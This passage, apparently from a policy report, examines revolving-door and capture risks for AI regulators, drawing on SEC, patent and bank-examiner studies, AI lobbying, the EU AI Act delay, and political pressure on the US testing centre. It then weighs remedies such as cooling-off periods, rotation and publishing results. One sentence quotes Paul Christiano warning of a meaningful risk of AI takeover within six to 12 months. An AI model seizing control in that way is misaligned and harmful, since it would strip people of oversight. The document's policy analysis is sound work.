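A study of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suggests the opposite. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (DeHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms.

SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defend clients against the agency had been tougher in their cases than those who joined less specialised firms. If they had been currying favour with future employers, their cases should have ended more gently. Compared with a lawyer whose new firm was at the median for this specialisation, one whose firm was at the 75th percentile had won 28% more in damages. That lawyer's cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against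 the chief executive. Law firms may want to hire the opponents who gave their clients the most trouble, which would give SEC lawyers a reason to show their skill.

However, some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, near the agency's leaders, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also could not include cases that the SEC never brought. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before an investigation reached litigation.

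The findings on patents and the SEC conflict. This may be because a patent examiner can quietly favour a company in a single file, whereas an SEC lawyer argues against a company in public and gains a reputation for winning. But bank examinations are also confidential, and Agarwal and colleagues found no revolving-door effect there. A 2025 review on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context*, also finds that the literature's conclusions vary by agency.

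An AI inspector's position looks closer to the patent examiner's, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and an inspector who wants to work on them will often be examining a likely employer. This conflict is likely to be worse when AI companies are hiring heavily. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* that more bank regulators leave for industry during booms, and patent examiners were most generous when firms were hiring. However, developers also need people who know how to pass a strict inspection, and inspectors can best show that knowledge by being tough.

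### What AI companies have sought

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, for example when companies tell lawmakers that regulation would hand victory to China. Experts named direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academics in ten, and the management of information, such as withholding details of how a model works, in nine. In seven, they mentioned status, since officials may defer to famous executives and engineers.

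Most of the experts didn't think the industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Stigler's concern that companies would use regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews. The experts said little about inspection because no authority was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. But one warned that technology companies had broken older laws for as long as ten years because enforcers neither understood the technology nor had the capacity to apply the law to it.

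Later research has identified more ways that companies exert influence, but has not measured how well they work. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a project that identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. The researchers drew these patterns from news articles, which can show what companies tried or what critics accused them of, but rarely whether a decision would have been different without that influence.

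Europe's delay of the high-risk rules is a good case for applying Carpenter and Moss's test. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked the European Commission to pause the Act's main requirements for two years. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed a delay. The final law postponed the requirements for hiring tools and other listed uses by 16 months, which gave the companies much of what they had asked for.

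It is much less clear that the delay went against the public interest. The technical standards and many of the national authorities were late, so without the delay companies would have had to follow rules that nobody had fully explained. Lawmakers also rejected part of the Commission's proposal by requiring that products claiming an exemption still be listed in the public register. But the delay has a lasting drawback, because more systems will reach the market in time to benefit from the grace period. The companies clearly had influence, but whether this was capture depends on how one weighs that drawback against the confusion of starting on time.

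### Political control of the US testing centre

The US centre that tests advanced models has come under pressure from the White House. In a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A new director took over the centre in April and left within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why it had stopped.

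Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

This is evidence of political control, which differs from capture. A president who directs an agency answers to voters, and may be harder on a company than the agency's own experts would be. Control becomes a form of capture if the industry uses the president to protect itself. The Associated Press didn't report that any company asked for the silence, and it reported that OpenAI called for more money and support for the centre. Companies may still benefit, because the silence keeps any bad results from their customers.

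*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could also try to sway a central AI regulator, because AI threatens their incomes. These groups might press it to be too strict.

### Access and expertise

The US centre relies on developers to let it test their models. If it published a damaging report, the developer could refuse to share its next model, so the centre has a reason to be cautious even if nobody threatens it. The AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand access and fine a company that refuses. But its staff still need the developer's engineers to explain how a model works, and can't easily tell what the engineers have left out.

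Some of the people best able to notice such gaps have worked for the developers. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US centre's predecessor in 2024. He now sits on OpenAI's board, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind to lead its research. Such moves could bring a developer's outlook into government or give a developer useful contacts there, but they don't show that the people involved are lenient. Kornbluh quotes Christiano warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months.

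People usually defend these moves by saying that regulators need staff who know the technology. The banking study supports this, since poorly trained and inexperienced examiners were more lenient. An authority that refused to hire anyone from a developer would reduce the influence companies have through jobs but increase the influence they have through information, because its staff would have to take more of what companies told them on trust. It would do better to hire these people and keep them off cases that involve their former employer. With only a dozen large developers, it can usually assign someone else.

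### Which remedies would help

A cooling-off period bars former officials from certain work for some time after they leave, and its effect depends on which work it covers. Robert Khuzami, who had run enforcement at the SEC, couldn't appear before the agency on behalf of his new law firm's clients for a year, but could still advise them behind the scenes, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*. A full ban on working for a company the official inspected would be stronger, but Tabakovic and Wollmann don't treat their results as grounds for recommending one, because it could keep talented people away from the agency and remove a motive to work hard.

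An authority could offset that disadvantage with higher pay. Suppose a one-year ban costs a departing specialist €150,000 in income, and specialists stay for three years on average. An extra €50,000 a year for each specialist would make up for it, which comes to €2.5 million a year for 50 specialists. A cheaper rule would require inspectors to report any job talks with a developer and immediately hand over that developer's cases. Someone would have to enforce that rule, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that government reviews of conflicts of interest are less rigorous for AI than for older industries.

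Rotation means that inspectors regularly change which companies they examine, so they have less time to form loyalties, but each has to learn a new company's systems. If 36 inspectors changed companies every three years and each needed 300 hours to learn the new systems, the authority would lose 3,600 hours a year, or the work of a little over two people. A small national authority with six specialists could hardly rotate them, because only one may understand a given kind of system.

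Rotating between authorities is riskier. Before the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors generally examined each bank together. When they began to alternate, the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that alternation made supervision more lenient. Random assignment of inspectors within one authority avoids this and lets managers check for favouritism. If one inspector finds violations in 10% of cases and others find them in 30% of similar cases, managers should review the files.

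Independent funding protects an authority from politicians who would cut its budget to help a company. Fees can provide this funding, but the authority shouldn't lose income when it acts against a company that pays them. Funding doesn't protect an authority's leaders from dismissal, and Kornbluh notes that the US Supreme Court has allowed the president to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. She therefore wants Congress to combine separate funding with specific duties, firm deadlines and default rules that take effect if the agency misses a deadline. A president could still replace the agency's head, but the new head couldn't stop a rule by doing nothing.

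Publishing results counters influence from both companies and politicians, and costs little. The AI Office already has to publish its decisions against companies whose AI systems it supervises. Favouritism is more likely to show in the cases it drops, which the SEC study couldn't cover. The Office could publish how many inspections it opened and closed at each large developer, and the reason for each closure once disclosure would no longer harm an investigation. Outsiders could then see whether it treats one developer more gently than the others. A legal duty to publish would be safer than a voluntary practice, since the US centre was able to stop publishing.
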